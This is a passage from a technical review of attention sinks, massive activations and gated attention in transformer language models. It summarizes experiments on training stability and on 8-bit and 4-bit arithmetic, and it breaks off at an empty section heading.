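The usual explanation extends Clark and colleagues' suggestion that BERT's separator token serves as a no-op. A head might need to contribute only when the text contains a certain kind of token. If the text has three irrelevant tokens with one-dimensional values of 2, −1 and 5, all three logits are 0, each token gets a third of the attention, and the head adds 2 to the residual stream when it should add nothing.

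Now the text starts with a token that has a value of 0.05 and a logit of 6. A relevant token has a logit of 10.

| Situation | Weight on the first token | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| No extra token, nothing relevant | none | 2.00 |
| Extra token, nothing relevant | 99.3% | 0.06 |
| Extra token, the token with value 5 relevant | 1.8% | 4.91 |

The extra token acts as a threshold, so ordinary tokens affect the output only if their logits are near or above 6. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the head cannot switch itself off directly, but it can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value is close to zero.

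### Deleting the first tokens

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Discarding the oldest entries limits the size of this store, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that many models' predictions become much worse as soon as the first tokens are gone. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

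The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. Removing them did damage because they took up a large part of the softmax's denominator. In the example above, deleting the first token raises the output of an idle head from 0.06 to 2, and in a real model this happens in many heads at once. Some models depended on these tokens much less. Removing them raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

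Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens become attention sinks because nearly every later token can see them. They wanted to make deployment more efficient. Keeping four extra tokens let models process texts of 4 million tokens, up to 22 times as fast as the workable alternative, but did not increase how much of the text the models could use at once.

### Zero or the mean

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a short text were massive. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The massive activations occurred in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first period or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and barely changed until layer 30.

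Massive activations differ from the outlier dimensions described by Dettmers and colleagues, which are large on many tokens. By their criterion, Llama-2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and Llama-2-13B has 25, and none coincides with a massive activation.

To find out what massive activations do, the team changed them once, in the layer where they first appear:

| Measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their mean |
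|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| Llama-2-13B, perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. The models therefore depend heavily on massive activations, but only as constants whose exact values carry almost no information about the text.

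Zeroing massive activations puts a model in a state that did not occur in training, so the test cannot show that a model trained without them would be worse. A separate experiment suggests it would not be. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in a small GPT-2 model its own learned key and value, and the model performed equally well without developing massive activations. They left the effect on training stability to future work.

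Vision transformers have a similar problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that some patches in uninformative background areas had unusually long vectors, which spoiled the models' attention maps. They concluded that the models were reusing these patches for internal computation. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, for the models to use instead made the maps smooth.

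Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether registers gather information about the whole image, in which case fixing their contents should reduce accuracy. They replaced every register in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, and classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models. So registers also act as constants in classification. The test did not cover tasks such as finding objects, where registers had also helped. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) aims for the same benefit without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors.

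### When sinks appear in training

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as a sink head if the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average, usually over a text of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B were sink heads on ordinary text and 91% were on random tokens. None were when the text was one token repeated 64 times, because identical tokens have identical vectors in a model like this, so no single one can stand out.

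They also trained models of about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them, and with too little data the models overfitted and the sinks disappeared. Raising the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 15% to 41%, but also raised the loss somewhat. With a coefficient of 5, the model learned poorly and had practically no sinks.

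Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as many queries. This alignment explains the high logits, since the key is shorter than other keys. The token's value vector is also short, as the no-op explanation requires. The best evidence that the softmax is responsible is that models of up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks with sigmoid attention, where each weight is independent of the others.

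### Active and dormant heads

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reproduces sinks in a task simple enough to analyze. After most characters, the next character is drawn from fixed probabilities. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeats the one that came before that trigger character. In a one-layer transformer, the feed-forward block learned the probabilities and the attention head learned to copy. After ordinary characters, the head was dormant and attended to the start token. Disabling the head ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions.

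Some heads in full-sized models behave the same way. One head in Llama-2-7B attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but is active in code. Disabling it substantially raised the loss on code but hardly changed the loss on Wikipedia, so a head that is dormant on one kind of text can still be useful on another.

The small task also shows how a sink grows. Suppose the feed-forward block already predicts the next character correctly, so anything the head adds is harmful. Let α be the start token's logit and let M other tokens have a logit of 0. Together they receive the weight

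M / (e^α + M), or about M · e^(−α) when α is large.

When the prediction is nearly correct, the extra loss is roughly proportional to the square of the unwanted addition, and so to e^(−2α). Under simple gradient descent, α then grows at a rate proportional to e^(−2α). This gives α ≈ ½ log t after t steps, so the logit keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

Meanwhile the start token's value vector shrinks, because the head now adds it at almost every position. A smaller value vector makes the start token an even better place for unused attention, so the growing attention to the start token and its shrinking value vector reinforce each other. The theory also allows stable solutions with small α, so it explains the sink's growth better than its final strength.

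*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* tests this explanation with two changes. Replacing softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, prevented both the high logits and the shrinking values. Replacing Adam with SGD in a three-layer model prevented massive activations but left the sinks in place, consistent with Adam's role in creating outliers. Both tests used only the toy task, but in public checkpoints of OLMo-7B, attention to the sink tokens rises early in training and their value vectors shrink between steps 10,000 and 100,000. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax models need sinks for tasks with similar triggers.

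### How a network recognizes the first token

Many models have no special start marker, and nearly any word can become a sink if it comes first. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the first token having no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention output is never an average.

Averaging makes vectors shorter. If value vectors have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of c, the expected squared length of a head's output is

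c + (1 − c) · Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the weight on token j. For the first token the sum is 1, so the output has length 1. With c = 0.25 and attention spread evenly over 16 tokens, the length is about 0.54. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 sixty-four tokens later. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink.

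The feed-forward blocks then amplify this difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, show how in Llama-2-7B. For the coordinates that become massive, the two functions that a SwiGLU block multiplies both respond to almost the same direction s in the input x, and the output is approximately

λ(s · x)²

with a very large λ. Doubling the input's component along s therefore quadruples the output. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggered this amplification when placed first. Periods and line breaks can trigger it too, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. The residual stream carries the large values forward until a late block adds nearly opposite values and cancels them.

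*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amplification takes place in one layer of each model. In Qwen3-4B, the normalization before that layer's feed-forward block has unusually large learned scales in the relevant coordinates, and the block enlarges the result further. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two separate layers adding massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B.

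Normalization then turns these large vectors into a reliable target for attention. In Llama-2-7B, with a width of 4,096, the two largest coordinates average about 2,557 and −1,507. Before the learned scale, RMSNorm reduces them to about 55 and −32, while a typical coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so all tokens with massive activations have nearly the same key, and a head can learn queries that match it.

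### Separating sinks from massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether sinks need massive activations, as this chain of events might suggest. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and changed one part of the setup at a time.

| Setup | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
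| Bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Heads of width 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Attention sinks can form without massive activations. Normalizing each block's output kept the residual stream from accumulating extreme values but left almost as many sinks. The two normally occur together because models normalize only the input to each block, which lets one block's huge output stay in the stream. Models with feed-forward designs other than SwiGLU also developed both, though some had much smaller activations.

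Narrow heads had few sinks, probably because they have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others. Weight decay increased the share of sink heads, as Gu and colleagues had found for moderate values, but limited the size of massive activations.

### Massive activations as a brake on gradients

If normalization removes a vector's length before each block, it is hard to see what a model gains from activations in the thousands. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the benefit lies in the backward pass. The gradient for the value vector of token s is

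Σ over t ≥ s of aₜₛgₜ

where aₜₛ is the attention that token t pays to token s, and gₜ is the gradient for the head's output at token t. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token 80% of their attention, any component their gradients share reaches it at 800 times its size. In the models they measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31.

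RMSNorm divides gradients by the size of its input, so massive activations shrink the gradients that accumulate at attention sinks before they reach earlier layers. On this account, massive activations grow because they have this effect.

The theory predicts that weakening those gradients in some other way should shrink massive activations but leave the sinks. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this by replacing each value vector v with

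v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned constant for each head. This passes little gradient to short value vectors, such as those of sinks. In a 300-million-parameter model, the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of its neighbors fell from 40.3 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank considerably, and the sinks remained.

The change also shortened the value vectors in the forward pass, which could itself have shrunk the massive activations. The researchers therefore trained another model, altering only the gradients of these vectors, and its massive activations shrank too. This is good evidence that gradients help create massive activations, at least in small Llama-style models.

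McClendon and colleagues add that the protection comes from the token's overall size rather than from one special coordinate. When they removed large coordinates one at a time in a 51-million-parameter model, the gradient multiplied by the vector's root mean square stayed almost constant, as the theory predicts. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%.

### Defect or useful mechanism?

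McClendon and colleagues also summarize an argument by Barbero and colleagues (2025) that sinks are useful because they limit over-mixing. Attention mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer moves one token's vector halfway toward another's. After ten layers, about a thousandth of the original difference remains. If a sink absorbs most of the attention, so that the vector moves only 5% of the way each time, about 60% remains. This argument is compatible with the no-op explanation, since a head that adds nothing to a token's vector doesn't mix in information from other tokens.

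Some evidence links sinks to better models. Doubling the training data in the 7-billion-parameter experiment lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5 and raised the share of sink heads from 46% to 63%. This is only a correlation, but Peng and colleagues tested the link more directly with two training changes that make the first-position sink form earlier. Both outperformed an ordinary transformer across a range of learning rates and amounts of data.

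The experiment that computed the loss only at positions beyond 1,024 is harder to reconcile with the over-mixing argument. If sinks mainly protected long contexts, they should have persisted, yet their share fell to 13% and perplexity did not change. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mostly help heads ignore distant tokens when only nearby ones matter. But their sink measure comes from Gu and colleagues, who apply it to 64-token texts. If Sun's team also used 64 tokens, they measured only positions excluded from the training loss and could have missed sinks that appear later in the text.

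Barbero and colleagues found that removing the start marker weakens sinks, but Peng and colleagues reply that averaging over all layers hides which layers are affected. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the marker affected only the first two layers, and from the third onward the share of sink heads was 95.4% with or without it. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87% to 2%, and the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. The sink at Mistral's start marker therefore seems to do little good, at least on the short texts in this test.

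Part of the case against attention sinks is that they have side effects. Massive activations make low-precision arithmetic harder, and attention maps are less informative when most of the weight goes to a meaningless token. Shi and colleagues argue for weakening sinks rather than removing them. They masked some of the coordinates that feed the sink's key in Qwen3-4B, without retraining it, and its scores rose slightly, from 53.8 to 54.3 on the knowledge test MMLU and from 86.7 to 87.5 on the science test ARC-Challenge.

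Models with another way to suppress a head's output provide stronger evidence that sinks are replaceable. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a gate that depends on the current input, the share of sink heads fell to 4.5%, and perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 without the gate. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) find in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that such gates also reduce the gradients that reach the first token's values. Models seem to need a way to suppress heads, and the one available in ordinary softmax attention is a sink. Sinks need not be a bad way to do this, since the models that Peng and colleagues trained to form sinks sooner performed about as well as models with gates.

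## 2023–2026: architectures that let an attention head do nothing

With ordinary softmax attention, a head can do nothing only if the model turns some token into an attention sink. Researchers have tried two more direct methods. One changes the softmax so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one, and the other multiplies the head's output by a learned gate that can go to zero. A 2023 paper on model compression tested both. By 2025, researchers were also using gates to stabilize training.

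### From outliers to idle heads

In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort of Qualcomm AI Research looked for the cause of activation outliers so that they could convert models to 8-bit integers without treating the outliers specially. They ran BERT on a language-understanding test and recorded every output of the later feed-forward layers that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. More than 97% of these outliers fell on separators, periods and commas. The coordinate with the most outliers belonged to a head that gave nearly all its attention to those tokens, whose value vectors were small. In a vision transformer, most outliers fell on uninformative background patches. Darcet and colleagues also described this pattern later that year.

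Clark and colleagues had already suggested that such heads perform a no-op. Bondarenko and colleagues added an explanation of how no-ops could produce outliers:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head puts almost all its attention on tokens with small value vectors.
2. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so pushing the other weights close to zero requires a large gap between logits.
3. LayerNorm shrinks large inputs before they reach the head, so the previous feed-forward block has to produce extreme values to create that gap.
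4. Because the unwanted weights never reach zero, the gradient keeps pushing the gap wider, and the outliers keep growing.

Later experiments support the first two steps better than the third. Sinks can form without massive activations, so a head can create a large gap without extreme values. But the explanation was testable, since it implied that outliers should shrink if heads had an easier way to do nothing.

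### Clipping and gating for 8-bit models

The first of their two remedies, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(z) + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, any weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero and passes no gradient. A BERT head reading 128 tokens can therefore output zero by spreading its attention evenly, which gives each token a weight of only 0.8%. Allowing exact zeros reduced BERT's largest activation from 735 to 20. Allowing exact ones instead (ζ = 1.03, γ = 0) left it at 741, which fits the explanation because only zeros help a head do nothing.

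Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and multiplies its result:

output = sigmoid(G(x)) · softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For each token, the gating function G computes one number per head from the input coordinates assigned to that head. This adds less than 0.009% to BERT's parameters. The outliers remained when the gates started almost fully open, and the model performed worse when they started almost closed.

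| Model and measure | Attention | Before conversion | Largest activation | After conversion to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M, perplexity | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer, accuracy | Standard | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
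| | Clipped | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

Clipping failed on OPT, the only one of the three models that generates text, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason is that each token in OPT can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Near the start of a text there are few such tokens, so attention weights can stay above the cutoff even when they are spread evenly.

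Gating worked on all three models but was less effective on a larger one, OPT with 1.3 billion parameters. There it lowered the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still far above the 12.2 measured before conversion to 8-bit. Gated models also performed slightly better before conversion in most cases, but the team warned that this might not hold for larger models. The team measured outliers and accuracy but did not test whether gating made training more stable.

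### Adding one to the denominator

Also in 2023, the programmer Evan Miller argued in a blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*, that softmax attention has a bug because it forces every head to contribute. His fix adds 1 to the denominator:

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ))

Since 1 = e⁰, this is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a logit of 0 and a value of zero. For example, suppose a head sees two tokens with one-dimensional values of 2 and 4:

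| Situation | Logits | Ordinary weights | Ordinary output | Weights with the added 1 | Output with the added 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither token relevant | −5, −5 | 50%, 50% | 3.00 | 0.7%, 0.7% | 0.04 |
| First token relevant | 5, −5 | 100%, 0% | 2.00 | 99.3%, 0% | 1.99 |

Ordinary softmax gives two logits of −5 the same weights as two logits of 5. Adding 1 to the denominator makes the weights depend on the logits' absolute level too, so a head can switch off by making all its logits very negative.

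Adding a fixed 1 to the softmax denominator becomes less effective as the text gets longer. If 8,192 irrelevant tokens each have a logit of −5, their exponentials sum to about 55, and they get 98% of the attention. Getting their share below 1% would require logits below about −13.6. With QK normalization and no learned gains, the logits of a head of width 128 cannot go below about −11.3, and at that limit the irrelevant tokens would still get 9% of the attention.

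Kaul and colleagues' modified softmax, which they combined with OrthoAdam, uses the same formula.

### Learned sinks in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4

A learned sink replaces the fixed 1 with a number that each head can adjust:

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ))

Setting b = 0 gives Miller's formula, and a very negative b gives ordinary softmax. If b is 10, logits of about −3.6 are low enough to keep the total attention on 8,192 irrelevant tokens below 1%. Including b adds one parameter per head.

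OpenAI's gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from August 2025, has such a sink in every head. *Why do attention sinks exist?*, an online explainer, notes that this design closely resembles Miller's proposal. The similarity does not show that OpenAI took the idea from him.

The link is clearer for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. It uses a learned sink that lets a head's total attention fall close to zero, and DeepSeek (2026) credits this to OpenAI and to work on attention sinks by Xiao and colleagues.

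DeepSeek-V4 may also need an explicit sink more than most models. It saves memory by using the same vector as both key and value, and it normalizes that vector just before attention. An ordinary sink token has a key that attracts attention and a value close to zero, but the normalization prevents any value in DeepSeek-V4 from being close to zero. Without the learned sink, the matrix applied after attention would have to map the sink token's value to roughly zero.

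### The Qwen gate

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of gates in attention, compared more than 30 variants. The work came from Alibaba's Qwen Team and four universities. Most comparisons used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens.

For an attention output Y and the block's normalized input X, the gated output is

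Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid. The team tried gates on the queries, keys and values, on each head's output, and on the output of the whole attention block. They also compared one gate per head with one per coordinate.

Gating each head's output worked best. With one gate per coordinate, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and the score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 58.8 to 60.8. Gates on the values came second, while gates on the queries, keys or final output had little effect.

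Extra parameters do not explain the gain. The best gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Using one gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and achieved 88% of the best gate's improvement.

Qiu and colleagues present this comparison first and discuss attention sinks only later, when they analyze why the best variants work. They may have done the research in a different order, but the paper does not present the gate as a remedy for sinks. Their stated reason for studying gates is that earlier designs had combined them with other changes, which made the gates' own contribution unclear. For example, in an architecture that uses gates to choose among several versions of a head, much of the benefit remained when there was only one version to choose.

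The Qwen researchers cite the work of Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm as the most closely related, but do not say that their design builds on it. They describe the earlier results as applying to encoder models such as BERT, although the Qualcomm team had also added gating to OPT, which generates text as Qwen models do. Judging how much the Qwen result owed to earlier research on attention sinks therefore means asking whether it would have happened without that research.

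In the analysis, the best gate nearly removed the sink, cutting the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Most gate values were close to zero, with a mean of 0.116, and the average magnitude of the attention output fell from 0.71 before gating to 0.05 after. Outputs in the model without gates were about as small, so the gates seem to have replaced the sink in keeping head outputs small.

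### Fewer spikes and higher learning rates

The stability tests used dense models with 1.7 billion parameters. The gated models had narrower feed-forward blocks so that all models had the same number of parameters. Over 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate nearly eliminated loss spikes and lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130.

A deeper model with 48 layers made training harder. The table shows its perplexity after 1 trillion tokens:

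| Peak learning rate | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 0.008 | Diverged | 7.078 |

Most of the improvement appeared at the lower learning rate, and raising the rate lowered perplexity only slightly further. In a shorter test on 400 billion tokens, raising the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 increased the gated model's perplexity from 7.288 to 7.325, though most benchmark scores improved. The gate clearly widened the range of usable learning rates, but the evidence that higher rates produced better models is mixed.

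Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate stabilizes training by shrinking massive activations, which cause rounding errors in BF16. But one of their experiments shows that limiting large values is not enough. They clipped the output of every attention and feed-forward block to between −100 and 100 before adding it to the residual stream, and training still failed at a learning rate of 0.008. An extra normalization after each block restored stability at that rate, but perplexity was 7.407, barely better than the 7.421 of an ordinary model trained at half the rate.

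The gate helped most with longer texts. The team trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 using YaRN, which rescales a model's position encoding. On a long-context test at 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Before the extension, they scored 79.8 and 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, so sinks did little harm within the trained length. The team suspects that changing the position encoding disrupts the sinks that ordinary models rely on, but did not test this directly.

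### Use in large models

Kim and colleagues note that Alibaba soon used the gate in Qwen3-Next. The later Qwen3.8-Next design extended gating to the residual stream, and the Qwen Team also saw fewer spikes in its stress tests of that design.

Arcee AI and two partner companies adopted the gate for Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites the reduction in loss spikes as a key reason. Trinity Large's final run, on 17 trillion tokens, had no loss spikes, and neither did the runs of two smaller models in the same family.

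This is weak evidence for the gate, because the model also used QK normalization, an extra normalization after each block, and the Muon optimizer. Its first few runs also failed. The load on the experts became increasingly uneven until some experts collapsed and the loss stopped improving. With little time left, the team made six changes at once, including a new way of balancing the experts, a return from 8-bit to BF16 arithmetic, and more dense layers at the start of the network. The gate was not among them, so the failed runs probably already had it. A gate on attention may prevent some loss spikes without preventing a failure that starts in the router.

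Trinity Large also handled long texts well, scoring 0.976 out of 1 on a retrieval test at 512,000 tokens, twice the length it was trained on. Sirovatka and colleagues credit the gate together with the attention layout, in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens and the rest use no position encoding.

### Is it the sinks or the non-linearity?

Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to non-linearity and to gates that are mostly closed. In ordinary attention, no non-linear step separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so in each head the two act like a single matrix whose rank is at most the head's width, here 128. Putting a non-linear step between them lets the head compute a wider range of functions. This explains why a gate has almost no effect when it comes after the output matrix instead of between the two.

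The second reason is that gates near zero filter out context that is irrelevant to the current token, which also makes sinks unnecessary. Several variants help separate the two explanations:

| Variant | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Mean gate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% | – |
| One gate per coordinate | 5.761 | 4.8% | 0.116 |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 0.172 |
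| Same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 0.271 |
| Gates on the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 0.221 |
| Gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 0.653 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 0.335 |

Removing attention sinks cannot fully explain the improvement from gating. Gates that could not go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but still achieved nearly half of the improvement. The rest appeared only when the gates could go all the way to zero. Sharing the same gates across all heads also gave almost the same perplexity as using one gate per head, even though the first token received four times as much attention with shared gates.

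Normalizing each head's output, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847. Normalization enlarges small outputs, which makes it harder for a head to contribute nothing. The gain is therefore hard to attribute to easier no-ops, which favors non-linearity as the explanation.

Non-linearity cannot fully explain the benefit of gating either. Qiu and colleagues credit it for the benefit of gates that ignore the input, yet such a gate only multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The next matrix could absorb that constant, so the gate does not let the model compute anything new. Its benefit must come from a change in how training proceeds or from chance, which cannot be ruled out because the paper gives no error bars. In another variant, the team added a purely linear function of the current token to the attention output. This lowered perplexity to 5.882 and achieved more than half of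 the best gate's improvement without any new non-linearity.

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues examined how the gate counteracts sinks. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs share a common component, which appears as a dominant direction in the covariance between tokens. The gate weakens this component because it acts differently on different tokens and coordinates. In a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters, the directions most aligned with sinks kept 74% of their standardized covariance after the gate, compared with 94.5% for the least aligned. When the researchers replaced each head's gates with their average, these figures rose to 95.7% and 99.0%, a much smaller difference.

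However, the selectivity is limited. Before standardization, both groups of directions kept between 4% and 5% of their energy, so the gate shrinks nearly everything. The preference for sink directions appears only in how the remaining signal varies between tokens.

The gate also acts on the gradients that *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* links to massive activations. Gates of 0.116 would cut an 800-fold build-up of gradient at the first token to about 93-fold, even if attention did not change. Kim and colleagues checked this by removing the gate from the gradient calculation in a trained model while keeping everything else fixed, and the first token's gradient grew. They also trained 410-million-parameter models with and without the gate:

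| Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to first token | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| First token's value gradient, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Largest activation | 320 | 67 |

These results help explain why sinks, large gradients and massive activations shrink together, but not why gated models predict text better. Simple linear predictors trained on each layer of the two models reached similar losses with and without the gate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that suppressing either sinks or massive activations can leave perplexity unchanged. Removing sinks may therefore matter more for long texts and low-precision arithmetic than for ordinary prediction.

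## 2022–2026: outliers and training in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Outliers do the most harm when they keep a team from using faster arithmetic. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply matrices twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in BF16, and four to six times as fast in 4-bit formats, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025). LLM.int8() made 8-bit arithmetic work for already trained models in 2022. Training is harder because rounding errors also enter the gradients and can add up over thousands of steps.

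### How one large value harms its neighbors

As with the 8-bit integers in LLM.int8(), numbers in a group usually share a scale that puts the largest of them at the format's maximum. How much the others lose to an outlier depends on the format. Suppose that the largest number is 60 and the others lie between −1 and 1:

| Format | Range of nonzero magnitudes | Levels left between −1 and 1 | Magnitudes that round to zero |
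|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 1 to 127 | 5 | below 0.24 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | about 0.002 to 448 | 157 | below 0.00013 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 0.5 to 6 | 1 | below 2.5 |

INT8 spaces its levels evenly, here 60/127 or about 0.47 apart, so the small numbers can only round to −0.94, −0.47, 0, 0.47 or 0.94. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, which place its levels closer together near zero, so the outlier causes much less rounding error in the small numbers. E2M1 has only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Anything below 1/24 of the group's maximum rounds to zero, which in this example means every number except the outlier.

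FP8 training is also vulnerable to sudden outliers when it uses delayed scaling, which sets the scale from the maxima of recent steps. Many programs use this method because finding the current maximum takes an extra pass through the data. If the recent maxima were around 6 and a value of 60 appears, the scaled value is about ten times the format's limit.

### SwiGLU outliers after 200 billion tokens

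Early FP8 experiments stopped at about 100 billion tokens and appeared stable. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture for much longer. The FP8 run diverged after about 200 billion tokens, while the same model in BF16 kept improving. Maximum activations were steady early in training, but large outliers were appearing sporadically by the time the run diverged.

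The team located the problem by keeping only the SwiGLU output in BF16. Training then converged, so neither normalization nor attention had caused the divergence.

A SwiGLU unit computes SiLU(a · x)(b · x), where a and b are learned vectors. If a and b point the same way, the unit can amplify its input quadratically, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found for massive activations in Llama-2-7B. In a unit that produced outliers, the correlation between a and b was low at first and rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion training tokens, as both vectors grew.

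Fishman and colleagues attribute the alignment to weight decay. Intuitively, parallel vectors give a large product with the least total weight. In their proof, training converges to a point where a = Mb and b = Ma for some symmetric matrix M, and they conclude that a = b or a = −b. This doesn't follow if M has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues, so the measured alignment is better evidence than the theorem.

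The remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, gives each unit i its own scale sᵢ. It multiplies the unit's output by sᵢ before rounding and divides by sᵢ after the next matrix multiplication. The function stays the same apart from rounding, and outliers can still occur. With Smooth-SwiGLU, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and matched the BF16 model on benchmarks.

Training in plain FP8 was 37% faster than in BF16 but diverged. Keeping the SwiGLU output in BF16 gave a 27% speed-up, and Smooth-SwiGLU gave 34%. Most of the usable speed-up therefore came from finding which tensor to keep in BF16, and Smooth-SwiGLU raised throughput by about another 5%.

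### DeepSeek-V3's smaller blocks

DeepSeek-V3 limits the damage from outliers without addressing their cause. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a separate scale for each group of 128 neighboring activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights, so an activation outlier can reduce the precision of at most 127 others. DeepSeek also accumulates sums at higher precision, because the 8-bit hardware in its NVIDIA Hopper chips keeps only about 14 bits when adding products.

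The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 8-bit training trials on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. Using many scales adds overhead because the chip has to move partial results around to apply them.

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats DeepSeek's custom software as a sign that earlier FP8 methods weren't yet economical. DeepSeek would have had little reason to write it if those methods had been stable enough. None of the earlier methods the paper lists used more than one scaling factor per row.

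### Designing the outliers away

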